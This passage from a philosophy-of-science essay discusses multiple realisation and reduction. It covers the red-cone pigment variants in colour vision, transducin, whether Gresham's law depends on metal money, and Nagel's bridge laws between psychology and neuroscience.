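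The most detailed example in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience* (Aizawa and Gillett 2011) is human colour vision. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, usually called red, green and blue cones. Each contains a pigment, and a protein in the pigment determines which wavelengths it absorbs best. In the red cones, position 180 in the protein's chain of amino acids holds alanine in about 44 per cent of people and serine in about 56 per cent. The alanine version absorbs light best at 552.4 nanometres and the serine version at 556.7.

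People with either version can have normal colour vision. Vision scientists usually test for this with Ishihara plates, circles of coloured dots in which people with normal colour vision can see a numeral. But in a finer test, people try to match yellow light of 589 nanometres by mixing green and red light, and those with different pigments choose different mixtures.

Vision scientists have kept normal colour vision as a single category and treat the differences in pigments as variation among individuals, although one pair of researchers suggested that sub-types might be useful. Vision scientists could instead have replaced the category with several narrower properties, one for each combination of pigments. Psychologists did something like this with memory when they found that brain damage could destroy one type and spare another. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that discovering different realisers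 doesn't by itself force scientists to split a higher-level kind. Whether they split it also depends on what the higher-level theory is for.

Polger and Shapiro deny that the pigments are a case of multiple realisation. They think that if the two versions lead to slightly different colour matches, the versions are like watches with minute hands of different lengths. They also think that counting such small differences would make multiple realisation too common to support the independence of psychology.

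Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, answers the first point with another protein, transducin, which helps to turn the pigment's response into a nerve signal. Transducin acts after the pigment absorbs light, so Aizawa argues that two people could have different versions of it and still match every colour identically. Even a very finely defined capacity would then have more than one realiser. This is a better example in principle, but the evidence is weaker because Aizawa and Gillett did not measure anyone's transducin. They supposed in 2011 that harmless variants exist, and Aizawa later cited known mutations as likely to affect how the protein works.

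Aizawa replies to the second point that something, such as sexual reproduction, can be common without being trivial. That is true, but Polger and Shapiro can still ask whether these cases block reduction. The pigment example doesn't seem to, because both proteins absorb light in the relevant range, and biochemists can describe that shared feature without listing amino acids. Aizawa and Gillett say that they are describing relations between properties, and leave the dispute about reduction aside.

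### Does Gresham's law depend on metal?

Gresham's law, Fodor's own example, may also have fewer kinds of physical realiser than he thought. Todorović and Bregant argue that it almost certainly applies only to metal money. In the early 1390s, the Duchess of Brabant's mint closely copied a rival's coins but used slightly less metal, and experts could profit by melting the originals, which nobody can do with shells or cheques. Todorović and Bregant count metal as a single physical realiser because all metals have electrons that move freely between atoms.

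But good money can disappear without anyone melting it, because people can hoard it. The bad money need not be metal, since the paper notes of the French Revolution drove out silver and gold. The good money was metal in that case, as it was in Athens and with the American quarters, so the historical examples partly support Todorović and Bregant. Their physical description of metals is less helpful. Free electrons explain why silver conducts electricity, but not why people prefer to keep it, since aluminium has free electrons too.

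Todorović argues more generally in *Revisiting Fodor's Argument Against the Unity of Science* that either Gresham's law is not multiply realised, or the basic sciences have multiply realised kinds as well. For example, if copper and silver are different realisers of money despite both being metals, they should also be different realisers of "metal", a kind that appears in laws about conduction. Fodor couldn't then use multiple realisation alone to separate economics from physics. He could answer that metals share a physical description that explains their conduction, whereas forms of money share none that explains hoarding. That seems a fair answer, but it makes his argument depend on the lack of a shared description, and much less on the number of realisers.

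### Fewer realisers, simpler links

If multiple realisation is rarer than Putnam and Fodor assumed, the reductions Nagel described are easier to achieve. Where a psychological kind matches one neural kind, scientists can state a simple bridge law without listing realisers. Polger and Shapiro expect this for some psychological kinds but not all. They also expect some neural kinds to match psychological kinds but be multiply realised in molecules. Aizawa suspects that memory is multiply realised at the molecular level, because mice, fruit flies and sea slugs use different proteins to form lasting memories. A bridge law between psychology and neuroscience could then be simple even if one between neuroscience and biochemistry needed several alternatives. Nagel could accept that, since he assessed each reduction as a relation between two particular sciences.

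A match between kinds still wouldn't be enough for a reduction, because connectability doesn't guarantee derivability. Even if neuroscientists found a single brain state for thirst, they would need neural laws to derive the search for water from that state.

Nagel offered general conditions for reduction, so one clear case of multiple realisation is enough to test them, and showing that most of the objection's examples are weak does not answer it either. Lyre argues that multiple realisation takes many forms and that reductionists need different answers for different classes of case. For temperature, physicists found a quantity that all the realisers share. For the electric fish, biologists might instead derive the change in frequency separately from the hindbrain circuit and the midbrain circuit. This would explain the behaviour of both known groups, but a law about every fish that avoids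 jamming would also require evidence that no third group uses a different mechanism.
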